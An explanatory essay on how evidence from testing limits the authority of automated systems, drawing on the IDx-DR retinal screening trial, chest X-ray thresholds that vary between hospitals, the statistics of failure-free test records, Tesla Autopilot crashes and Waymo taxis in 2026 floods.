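A staff member takes two photographs of each eye and sends them to the company's server. One algorithm checks whether the photographs show the right area with adequate focus, colour and exposure. If they do, another looks for signs of disease and combines them into a single result. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* lists the two possible messages to the doctor: refer the patient to an eye specialist if the result is positive, or screen the patient again in 12 months if it is negative.

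Only the word "automatically" in the indications conveys that no clinician has to read the photographs. FDA explains elsewhere in its decision that the word means "without physician assistance". The device's authority is still quite narrow because, as *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) points out, it screens patients for referral and does not make final diagnoses. A false positive therefore does limited harm, since a specialist will examine the patient before any treatment. The device has the most power over the patients it clears, because nobody routinely checks a negative result.

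When the photographs are not good enough, the device reports "insufficient quality" and gives no result about the disease. In the trial that led to its authorisation, staff could make three attempts. If all three failed, they used eye drops to widen the patient's pupils and tried up to three more times. FDA tells doctors to immediately retest a patient who gets no result, or to refer them to a specialist. Withholding a result enforces part of the envelope, but it does not mean that the patient is healthy. The trial included 33 people whose photographs the device rejected after repeated attempts but whose eyes experts could grade, and ten of them had more than mild disease.

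### The trial behind the authorisation

The evidence for this authority came mainly from a trial that IDx funded and its founder, Michael Abràmoff, led. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial in detail. To reduce the conflict of interest, an outside firm locked the software before the trial began and kept IDx away from the results until the end.

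The trial ran at ten US primary care practices between January and July 2017 and enrolled 900 people aged 22 or older. Existing staff at each practice, none of whom had photographed eyes before, operated the device after one four-hour training session. A professional photographer then used a different camera to capture a larger area of each retina, and a scanner to measure its thickness. Three expert graders in Wisconsin read the photographs without seeing the device's results. Partway through, the team began seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar so the trial would include enough cases of disease.

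The final analysis covered 819 people. The device detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and gave the other 25 a negative result. It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without more than mild disease, a specificity of 89.5%. After statistical modelling, which also corrected specificity for the deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients, the figures were 87.2% and 90.7%. The device detected every case of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form.

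To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, and it did so comfortably. Abràmoff and colleagues also report that sensitivity exceeded a target of 85%. The estimate did, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target. The experts also could not grade the eyes of 40 people. If the device had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

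An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test. The primary care trial was harder, partly because novices took the photographs and the graders could see areas of the retina that the device could not. Anyone who authorised the device based on the laboratory result would have expected it to miss about three cases in a hundred, but it missed about thirteen in primary care.

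Even so, the device compares well with doctors. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by a similar standard. The comparison is rough because these studies involved different patients. In many clinics, the alternative to the device is no examination, since fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should.

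That last figure also weakens part of FDA's argument for accepting missed cases. FDA reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, that later screenings would give more chances to find it, and that some patients would see an eye specialist every year anyway. These safeguards work only if patients come back, and many people with diabetes do not.

Many of the device's limits came from the conditions of its trial, which excluded people with visual symptoms, certain diagnosed eye diseases or previous laser treatment, and used only the Topcon NW400. The trial's published list of exclusions does not include pregnancy, although staff could turn away anyone whose condition they thought unsuitable. Retinopathy can worsen quickly during pregnancy, so waiting a year after a false negative would be riskier.

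### Evidence and authorisation since 2018

FDA cleared an updated version of IDx-DR in 2022. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the update had a sensitivity of 87.7%, compared with 87.4% for the original, and slightly higher specificity. The maker and FDA had agreed in 2018 on how large a software change would require a new submission. The indications still name only one camera, even though FDA's clearance for a rival device, EyeArt, names three.

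The choice of camera matters because the Topcon is a tabletop machine that many poorer clinics cannot afford or find room for. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues adapted the software for a cheaper handheld camera and tested it in a new trial with 626 people (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, 2024). The handheld camera takes one photograph of each eye, with less contrast and a smaller field of view. Sensitivity fell to 81.5% and specificity to 82.2%. The software missed 14 of the 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, mostly because the damage lay outside the photograph.

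The camera caused most of the loss of accuracy. When the Wisconsin graders saw only the handheld photographs, they detected 67.2% of the diseased eyes, while the software detected 79.6%. The choice of reference standard affects the reported accuracy just as much. The software's sensitivity was 97.3% when measured against the graders' readings of the same photographs. A manufacturer that reported only this comparison could make the device look far more accurate than it would be for patients.

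Abràmoff and colleagues argue that the cheaper camera could still find more disease overall. Dividing the two sensitivities gives the break-even point:

87.2% ÷ 81.5% ≈ 1.07

The handheld version would therefore find more cases if it reached at least 7% more people with the disease. This argument is reasonable for a population where most people go unexamined, but it is less reassuring for a patient who could have had the more accurate test. It also depends on how many more patients clinics screen, which the trial did not measure.

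The handheld version also may not meet the standard now expected of autonomous devices. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* (Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff, 2025) puts the requirement at 80% for the lower confidence limits of both sensitivity and specificity. In the handheld trial these limits were 76.9% and 78.4%, though both met the trial's own targets. The maker's US indications still name only the Topcon camera, so a clinic using the handheld one would be outside the indicated use despite the new evidence.

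The original device has spread, but its use is still limited. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the maker's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using it, and adds that the maker, unusually, accepts contractual liability for the device's results. Hunt and colleagues estimate that even the most widely used medical AI devices reach fewer than 1% of the patients who could benefit.

Other companies have followed IDx into the category that FDA created for IDx-DR. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three trials of another autonomous device, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in total. FDA cleared a further device, iPredict-DR, in July 2026, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. All devices in the category must meet the requirements that FDA set in the IDx-DR decision. The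 manufacturer must test the device in the conditions where people will use it, measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera, and provide training. The labelling must describe the patients and clinics in the trial and warn against using the device to screen for other diseases.

### Comparison with an operational design domain

An intended-use statement covers two things that SAE International defines separately for cars. The patients, users and setting correspond roughly to the ODD, and the operating principle corresponds to the level of automation. If the statement omits the operating principle, a hospital is like a driver who knows which roads a car can use but not whether to keep watching the road.

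IDx-DR's main conditions can be written in the same form as the airport shuttle's ODD:

Envelope = (age ≥ 22) ∧ (diagnosed diabetes) ∧ (no diagnosed retinopathy) ∧ (no visual symptoms) ∧ (not pregnant) ∧ (trained operator) ∧ (Topcon NW400) ∧ (sufficient image quality)

The device's image-quality algorithm checks only the last condition in the formula, even though the formula looks as precise as the shuttle's. Software could in principle identify the camera from data stored with the photograph, and a clinic could supply the patient's age from its records. But the operator has to ask about symptoms and pregnancy, and the patient has to answer accurately. If a 45-year-old patient has noticed floaters but does not mention them, the photographs may be excellent and the device may give a negative result, even though the patient should not have had the test.

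Better image analysis would not completely solve this problem, because some of the conditions for use are not visible in the eye. Two patients may have identical retinal damage, but if a doctor has already diagnosed one of them, only the other is within the intended use. The diagnosis is in the patient's medical records, which may be at another clinic.

Most of the statement is therefore text for people to read and apply. This makes it somewhat flexible, since a nurse can understand "visual symptoms" without a numerical threshold, but the limits work only if busy staff know them and remember to ask. A clinic can rely less on memory by adding the questions to its booking software and blocking the test when an answer rules it out, though this enforces the limits only as reliably as patients and staff answer the questions.

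Legally, a manufacturer's advertisements are part of the evidence of what a medical device is for, whereas a car's ODD depends on the system's design, and exaggerated advertising does not change it. If a salesperson tells a clinic that an eye-screening device also works for glaucoma, the company may have given the device a new intended use that it has no evidence to support, even though the software has not changed.

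## The argument from validation to authority

Operational design domains and intended-use statements both depend on a short argument about evidence:

1. A system should have authority only where someone has demonstrated that it is reliable.
2. Tests under a set of conditions, D, demonstrate its reliability for D only.
3. Its authority should therefore extend to D and no further.

The argument keeps the amount of proof required manageable. The maker of an airport shuttle, for example, has to show that it works at the airport where it will run, not on every road. If the resulting permission is too narrow, the maker can run more tests and ask for a wider one.

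The argument establishes only that authority should go no further than D. Whether the system should have authority throughout D also depends on how many failures are acceptable and whether people object to a machine making that kind of decision at all.

### Gaps inside the stated conditions

Nobody tests a system in every situation in D, so the evidence may miss parts of D. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes these gaps using four sets, each inside the one before. W is everything a system could meet in the world. C is the system's ODD. M is the part of the ODD that the machine-learning model represents adequately, and B consists of gaps inside M where the model still makes errors. The example is the component that recognises traffic signs in a car built for Europe.

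| Where the sign falls | Example | Source of the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In W but outside C | A Chinese traffic sign | The manufacturer did not design the car for it |
| In C but outside M | A rare sign that appears in only a few training images | Too little data |
| In B | A sign the model never learned, because engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score | The training process |

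The ODD excludes only the Chinese sign. A car that misreads either of the other two signs is still inside its ODD, so it still has authority to drive itself. An overall score can easily hide this kind of error. If 20 out of 10,000 test images show a particular sign, a model that misreads all 20 can still score 99.8%.

Hodge and colleagues want training and test data to be complete (covering the whole ODD) and balanced (containing suitable proportions of each kind of case). Both are hard because some situations are too dangerous or expensive to record.

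A manufacturer could also redraw the ODD to match the test results. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, do this for a car that parks itself after the driver gets out. They find the limits of safe operation by applying a decision tree, which learns if-then rules from data, to simulation records. The limits depend on combinations of light, visibility, sun angle, speed and rain. But the published rules are not yet usable as an ODD, because two of them contradict each other for a car driving at 60 km/h in dry weather when all other conditions are the same.

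### What a clean test record shows

Some arithmetic shows how large the gaps can be. Suppose an automated taxi, whose ODD includes heavy rain, completes 30,000 trips without a failure. If the probability of failure on each trip is p and the trips are independent, the probability of n trips without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np). Statisticians often look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

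e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 30,000 trips, this gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. The true rate may be much lower.

ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise even when no component is faulty, uses the same formula to set how far a test fleet must drive. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that the result is valid only if the test sufficiently covers the relevant scenarios, including hazardous ones that nobody has yet identified.

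Now suppose that only 1% of the taxi's trips were in heavy rain, and that 1% of those also passed through roadworks.

| Conditions | Trips without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All trips | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Heavy rain | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| Heavy rain and roadworks | 3 | 63 in 100 |

A passenger in heavy rain therefore has a guarantee a hundred times weaker than the headline figure, and the record shows almost nothing about heavy rain with roadworks. (The last figure comes from the exact formula because the 3/n shortcut does not work for so few trips.) The company would need 30,000 rainy trips, out of three million in all, to bring the bound for rain down to 1 in 10,000 through ordinary driving.

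Even these figures are optimistic, because the calculation treats the trips as independent. If all 300 rainy trips were in the same two storms, they provide much less information than 300 trips spread over a year.

The company could instead seek out rain or simulate it. The industry favours this approach, called scenario-based testing, because waiting for rare conditions is slow and expensive. If the company divided its 30,000 trips equally among ten sets of conditions, heavy rain would get 3,000 trips and the bound would improve to 1 in 1,000.

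However, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that scenario-based testing is not always better than ordinary driving. It works well when failures are concentrated in a condition that is rare on the road, but ordinary driving can do better when the condition is common. They also warn that a team can test every scenario on its list and still not know the risk per trip, because the list does not include how often each scenario occurs. Finding more faults does not necessarily make a car much safer. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

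Sorting the evidence by condition also requires detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count evidence within an "operational slice", such as dry daytime driving at city junctions with traffic lights, within one speed range and with one software version. Their example is a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes, so it can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. If the records don't distinguish these two kinds of failure, analysts can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data cautiously.

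### The same conditions in different proportions

A system can also become less reliable without meeting any new conditions, if the difficult ones become more common. Zhao and colleagues compare an ODD to what software engineers call an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs. The ODD is like a profile with the frequencies left out. The overall failure rate depends on those frequencies:

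overall failure rate = Σ (failure rate in condition i × share of trips in condition i)

Suppose the taxi fails on 1 in 100,000 dry trips and 1 in 1,000 trips in heavy rain. The company tests it in a city where 1% of trips are in heavy rain, then starts service in another city during the monsoon, when 30% are.

- Test city: (0.99 × 0.00001) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00002, or about 1 in 50,000
- Monsoon city: (0.70 × 0.00001) + (0.30 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00031, or about 1 in 3,300

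The failure rate has risen about fifteenfold, although the taxi has not left its ODD and nobody has changed its software. The rate is now about three times the maximum of 1 in 10,000 that the test seemed to guarantee. The test could easily have missed the problem, because a taxi with these failure rates has a 55% chance of completing 30,000 trips in the test city without a failure. In the monsoon city, it would fail about nine times in the same number of trips.

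The company could have calculated a more accurate guarantee before moving. At the same 95% confidence, the worst case for the monsoon city consistent with the clean record is a taxi that never fails in dry weather and fails on 1 in 100 trips in heavy rain. With 30% of trips in heavy rain, its overall failure rate would be 0.3 × 1/100, or about 1 in 330.

The company can answer this problem by showing that the taxi is safe enough in each condition its ODD allows. Any mixture of those conditions is then safe enough too, because the overall rate is a weighted average and can't exceed the rate in the worst condition. If the company can't show that the taxi is safe enough in heavy rain, it should remove heavy rain from the ODD. Tests can therefore still demonstrate reliability for D, provided that D contains only conditions they sampled often enough. This restriction can make D much smaller than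 the manufacturer would like. It also protects only against changes in the mix of conditions that someone thought to separate, and in medicine it is often unclear which conditions to separate.

### One threshold in several hospitals

In a well-known example, *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning–Based Automated Detection Algorithm*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019) trained a program to detect chest X-rays showing lung cancer, tuberculosis, pneumonia or a collapsed lung. The program gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 1, and any score above a chosen threshold counts as abnormal. At one of the team's thresholds, 0.16, the program caught 95% of the abnormal X-rays in an in-house test and cleared 75% of the normal ones.

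The team then applied the same threshold to new X-rays from five institutions. They also reported AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal X-ray gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one.

| Institution | AUROC | Abnormal X-rays caught (sensitivity) | Normal X-rays cleared (specificity) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, Korea (source of the training data) | 0.983 | 0.913 | 1.000 |
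| B, Korea | 0.979 | 0.973 | 0.880 |
| C, Korea | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.633 |
| D, Korea | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| E, France | 0.973 | 0.979 | 0.566 |

The program ranked X-rays almost equally well everywhere, but its false alarm rate at the same threshold varied. It raised no false alarms at the institution that supplied its training data but wrongly flagged 43 of every 100 normal X-rays in France, apparently because normal X-rays there tended to get higher scores.

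Hwang and colleagues described the program's performance as "excellent and consistent", which fairly describes the ranking. Later that year, Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019), in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, cited the same specificities as a sign that thresholds may not work in new populations. The threshold matters more for authority, because a program that acts alone acts on the verdict, not the ranking. Few developers at the time would have noticed such a problem. Kelly and colleagues cite a review of 516 studies of AI for medical images, only 6% of which had tested the software on data from outside institutions.

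The size of the effect is uncertain because each institution supplied only about a hundred normal X-rays. The 95% confidence interval for the French figure runs from 0.462 to 0.665. The size of the effect also depends on the threshold. At a stricter threshold of 0.46, specificity ranged only from 0.848 to 1.000, but the program missed more disease at four of the five institutions.

A commercial product showed similar variation in July 2026. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested hChestXR, which has a CE mark, at the manufacturer's threshold on 940 adults at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. Between hospitals, specificity ranged from 73% to 92% for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, and from 81% to 100% for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

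The change-of-mix problem also appears here. Consolidation was visible in 5% of patients at one hospital and 28% at another, and the share of consolidation alarms that were correct ranged from 27% to 72%, so a doctor could reasonably trust an alarm at one hospital and doubt the same alarm at another. Basar and colleagues treat the differences between hospitals as exploratory, partly because some findings were rare. They also had only the program's yes-or-no outputs, so they could not check whether a different threshold at each hospital would have solved the problem.

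An intended-use statement for "adults having a chest X-ray" would cover all of these hospitals. The differences might come from the X-ray machines, the image processing or the patients, and neither study establishes which. A manufacturer therefore can't solve the problem by adding a condition to the statement, unless it requires each hospital to check the program on its own patients first.

### When the human alternative is worse

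If a machine does not do a job, a person usually does it instead, and outside D the person may do it worse than the machine would have. The argument also leaves out this risk by treating the refusal of authority as the safe choice.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the policy institute RAND, made a well-known version of this case. They modelled putting automated cars on sale when the cars were only 10% safer than the average human driver, and compared this with waiting until the cars were 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting did not save lives under any of the conditions they explored. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, introducing the cars earlier could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

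This is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but it does not remove the need for evidence. The model assumes that the cars are already 10% safer, and someone would have to demonstrate that. The objection does change the standard of proof. A machine should have authority where the evidence shows that it does better than whoever would otherwise do the job, even if it still fails sometimes.

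For some automated cars, this evidence now exists. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison covering 7.1 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis. Their rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% below the human benchmark, and their rate of police-reported crashes was 55% below it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in four cities, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers. In those cities, taking away the cars' authority would probably lead to more injuries.

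Averages like these don't show that automated cars are better in every condition. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* also describes a study that compared human and automated driving in matched scenarios. Accidents were less likely with automation in most of them, but 5.25 times as frequent at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as frequent when turning. The study included cars with driver assistance as well as automated ones, so its figures don't describe Waymo's taxis, but they show why analysts should compare automated and human driving separately for each condition. Waymo accepted this principle in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), which described human benchmarks that the company could tailor to different ODDs.

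Knowing that humans are bad at a task doesn't show that a machine is better at it when there is little evidence about the machine. Suppose that human drivers fail on 1 trip in 2,000 in heavy rain, and that the taxi has completed its 300 rainy trips without a failure. A taxi that fails twice as often as the humans would have a 74% chance of producing that record, and one that fails a fifth as often would have a 97% chance, so the record does little to show which kind of taxi this is.

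Refusing authority to an automated system does the most harm where no human can do the work instead. AI programs that look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays have detected 86% to 91% of cases in parts of sub-Saharan Africa where the disease is common. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* puts this at or above the level of general physicians and notes that the programs do not need a radiologist on site. In a clinic where nobody can read X-rays, refusing to let the program read them may leave them unread.

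Even then, the comparison with humans has to come from the place where the program will be used. Hwang and colleagues tested their program against 15 physicians, and it ranked X-rays better than even the specialist chest radiologists, with an AUROC of 0.983 against 0.932. But every X-ray in this comparison came from institution A, where the program raised no false alarms. The study therefore doesn't show whether the program would have done better than doctors in France.

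The best reply to the objection is that a developer can usually gather the missing evidence without giving the machine full authority. The taxi company can put a safety driver in the car when it rains. A clinic can let a program decide who needs a laboratory test for tuberculosis, but not who has the disease, so that a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test. Any harm from refusing full authority then lasts only until the evidence is in. This reply is weaker when failures are so rare that the evidence would take years to collect. If human drivers are doing badly in the meantime, a regulator may have to decide on weak evidence, and the argument from validation offers little help with that decision.

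### Evidence that carries over

Test results also seem to be some guide to performance outside the tested conditions. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of machine-learning models on familiar and unfamiliar data, including photographs of everyday objects, satellite images and wildlife-camera pictures. Models that were more accurate on the familiar data were usually more accurate on the unfamiliar data too. The relationship was weaker in some cases, such as one set of medical tissue images.

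This result is more useful for choosing a model than for deciding whether to give it authority. If one model's accuracy falls from 95% to 80% in a new setting and another's falls from 90% to 70%, the first is still better, but both may be too inaccurate to act alone.

The relationship can also reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment with coloured images of handwritten digits, in which colour was a misleading clue to the right answer. When many of the training labels were wrong, the models that did best on familiar data did worst on new data. Stopping training before the models memorised the wrong labels restored the usual pattern. A developer therefore can't assume the usual pattern will hold without knowing how clean the training data are.

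Another approach is to run several models on unlabelled data from the new setting and measure how often they agree. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), agreement predicted how the models ranked by accuracy on two unfamiliar datasets, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979 (1 is a perfect match), even though the models' confidence scores had become unreliable. But a correct ranking does not show how often the best model will fail.

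Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, address safety more directly. They ask how much old evidence should count when an automated car's conditions change, and criticise the common practice of reusing all of it or none of it. In their example, a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter is about to drive there in spring and summer. The roads and the software stay the same, but difficult scenarios fall from 14% of driving to 9%.

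The calculation starts with an assessor who is 90% confident that the car will be no more likely to fail in summer than in winter, and 80% confident, for each season, that it fails in no more than 1 scenario in 10,000. The aim is to show that it fails in no more than 1 scenario in 1,000 in summer. Many sets of more detailed beliefs are compatible with these figures, so the method calculates the lowest confidence in the summer claim that any of them supports.

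With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence, that confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, so a winter scenario counts for roughly an eighth of a summer one. Each additional winter scenario adds less than the one before, because the starting beliefs limit how high the confidence can go.

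The numbers are illustrative, and much of the final confidence comes from the assumed 80%. The judgment that summer is no worse could also be mistaken, since there may be less rain but many more cyclists. The method gives no such help to a company moving from summer to winter, or to the taxi company moving to its monsoon city, because neither could argue that the new conditions are no worse.

The conclusion that authority should extend to D "and no further" is therefore too strong if it means that evidence from D is worthless in a new place. A more defensible reading is that someone must show that the evidence carries over before authority expands. Comparing the two places can be part of showing this, but it should usually be combined with some tests in the new one.

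Medical researchers already recommend checks of this kind. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing medical AI, calls for testing at independent institutions and reporting results for each site as well as an average. For tuberculosis programs, *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* notes that the World Health Organization recommends studies to set the right threshold for each population, and *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* describes this kind of calibration in a district of Manila. The best threshold can change considerably. In *Validating the effectiveness of an AI algorithm for pulmonary tuberculosis screening*, a program ranked X-rays well, with an AUROC of 0.960, but its best threshold was 0.085, compared with 0.350 in earlier testing, although that testing used a previous version of the software.

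How much data these checks require depends mainly on how rare the failures are. About a hundred normal X-rays from the French institution were enough to show that the chest X-ray program was raising far too many false alarms there. A hospital could collect that many quickly. A hundred taxi trips without a failure in a new city would rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 100, and no one would accept a rate that high from a human driver.

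## How systems come to operate outside their validated conditions

A manufacturer can have good evidence for every condition in a system's envelope, and the system can still end up working in conditions that nobody has validated. This happens in at least four ways:

- A person uses the system where its maker did not intend it to work.
- Conditions change while the system is running.
- A condition keeps its name but its contents change. A freeway is still a freeway after a road crew closes one of its lanes.
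- The data that the system receives change gradually, as often happens in hospitals.

Someone has to define an envelope's limits, monitor them and enforce them. Any of these tasks can fail, and the remedy depends on which one did.

### A driver-assistance system on the wrong roads

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it. Tesla told owners to use its steering function, Autosteer, on limited-access highways, which have entry ramps and no cross traffic. The software did not enforce this limit and would steer on almost any road with clear lane markings.

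On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across a highway with ordinary junctions, into the path of a Tesla Model S on Autopilot. Neither the car nor its driver braked, and the driver died when the car hit the trailer at 74 mph. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems and a Tractor-Semitrailer Truck* (2017), Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the car had sensed the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention. It also criticised Autopilot's design for letting the driver ignore the road for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against.

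The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict such systems to "those conditions for which they were designed". Tesla did not do so, and on 1 March 2019 a very similar crash killed another driver in Delray Beach, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before his Model 3 hit a lorry crossing the highway, and the car did not detect his hands on the wheel for roughly the last eight seconds. This time the NTSB named Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot worked as a contributing cause. It also faulted the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), for having no way to check that manufacturers built in such limits.

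Tesla told the investigators that operational design limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where using it is acceptable. Under SAE International's scale, the driver does make that decision at Level 2, but every Level 2 feature also has a limited ODD, and nothing in the scale prevents a manufacturer from enforcing the limit. Tesla's position also relies on the driver's judgment in the situation where the NTSB had found it weakest, since a driver who trusts the system too much is unlikely to check whether the road suits it.

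Better enforcement would have prevented this kind of use outside the validated conditions. The operating domain was defined clearly enough, and compliance was easy to monitor because junctions are on the map and do not move. General Motors showed that locking a system to its domain was practical in 2017, when it launched Super Cruise, a similar system that worked only on highways the company had mapped. In Delray Beach, such a lock would have stopped the driver from engaging the system ten seconds before the crash. He might still not have watched the road, but he would have had to steer.

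In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the US. In the recall notice, Tesla acknowledged that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that added more prominent warnings and extra checks on the driver's attention, but drivers could still use Autosteer on roads with cross traffic. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to have played a part. It immediately opened a review of whether the recall had worked, citing 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software.

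A jury has since found Tesla, as well as the driver, responsible for a fatal crash on Autopilot. In 2019 a Model S ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and killed a woman standing beside a parked car. The driver had been reaching for his phone. In August 2025 the federal jury in Miami put a third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

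Tesla had stopped including Autosteer in new cars in the US and Canada a month earlier. Buyers who want automatic steering now pay for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla intends for city streets as well as highways, so its stated use includes cross traffic. This removes the mismatch between the system's stated limits and the roads where people use it, but the driver still has to supervise, and the change does not by itself stop drivers from trusting the system too much.

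### Floods

A driverless taxi can set off in permitted conditions and meet a flood ten minutes later. On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco, and water spouted out of manholes on Oak Street. A Waymo taxi stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still passable, according to Barmann's *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that it was one of several that caused traffic jams that day. Waymo had seen the storm coming and had already reduced its fleet, but it did not suspend the service until about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

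Waymo's cars had been having problems in floods since the spring. On 20 April, an empty car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the water swept the car into a creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because any of them might have done the same on faster roads.

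In San Antonio, monitoring gave the car the information it needed to stop, but enforcement failed because the software only slowed the car for possible deep water.

Waymo first responded, on the same day, by narrowing the cars' "approved scope of operation". It used weather information and changes to the cars' maps to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. This was quick and did not depend on new driving software. But somebody had to know about the risk before a car arrived, so much of the monitoring shifted from the car's sensors to forecasts and alerts.

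The weakness of this approach became clear a month later, on 20 May, when storms flooded roads in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert. One empty car got stuck and had to be recovered, and Waymo told AJC (2026), the city's newspaper, that a handful of others had been held up.

One of the paper's staff was in a Waymo during the storm and got stuck three times. The car first tried to pull over for safety but went into a flooded church car park, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed and sat there for several minutes before getting out without help. Under a bridge, it took the lane with more water, although cars in the other lane were moving, and an agent had to reverse it again. The journey, which normally takes 20 minutes, took two and a half hours. This is one passenger's account, but it suggests that the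 car's sensors could not reliably substitute for the missing alert, and that even pulling over can go wrong when the car misjudges its surroundings.

Waymo said weather-service alerts are only one input it monitors. It did not answer AJC's question about how a car would respond to flooding from another cause, such as a burst water main. Forecasts would not help in that case, and a weather-based limit would not cover it.

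Waymo suspended service in Atlanta and three Texas cities, while San Antonio remained closed until September. By then, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026), the company had sped up its weather alerts and improved the cars' ability to detect floodwater and reroute.

The car on Oak Street two months later did stop before the water. This satisfied the rule that a system must not continue outside its limits, but the car stopped where other drivers needed to get past. San Diego's public transport agency had warned of this problem when Waymo applied to expand its service. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) summarises the protest, in which the agency argued that stopped cars could block streets and tram tracks, as happened during a San Francisco power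 cut in December 2025. Commission staff approved the application in August, finding that the protest raised matters outside their authority.

Before the next big storm, Waymo paused rides in the Bay Area rather than rely on the cars. The pause began on Monday 23 November because of the forecast for Thanksgiving week, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Pausing avoids the problem when forecasters see the storm coming, but it leaves riders without the service. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, had told TTNews in May that pausing was the right short-term decision, but that a robotaxi service must eventually be able to work in bad weather.

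The storm in San Francisco may not have taken any car outside its approved ODD. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes the ODD that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025. It covers "all rain, fog, and other conditions" and excludes only widespread snow or ice on the road. It does not mention floods. Waymo may also restrict its cars further at any time, for example in certain weather, as it did when it reduced the fleet and then paused the service. The cars therefore operate under both the very broad limits that the DMV has approved and narrower ones that Waymo adjusts from day to day. A car in a flood can be well within the DMV's limits even when the conditions are far beyond any that Waymo has shown it can handle.

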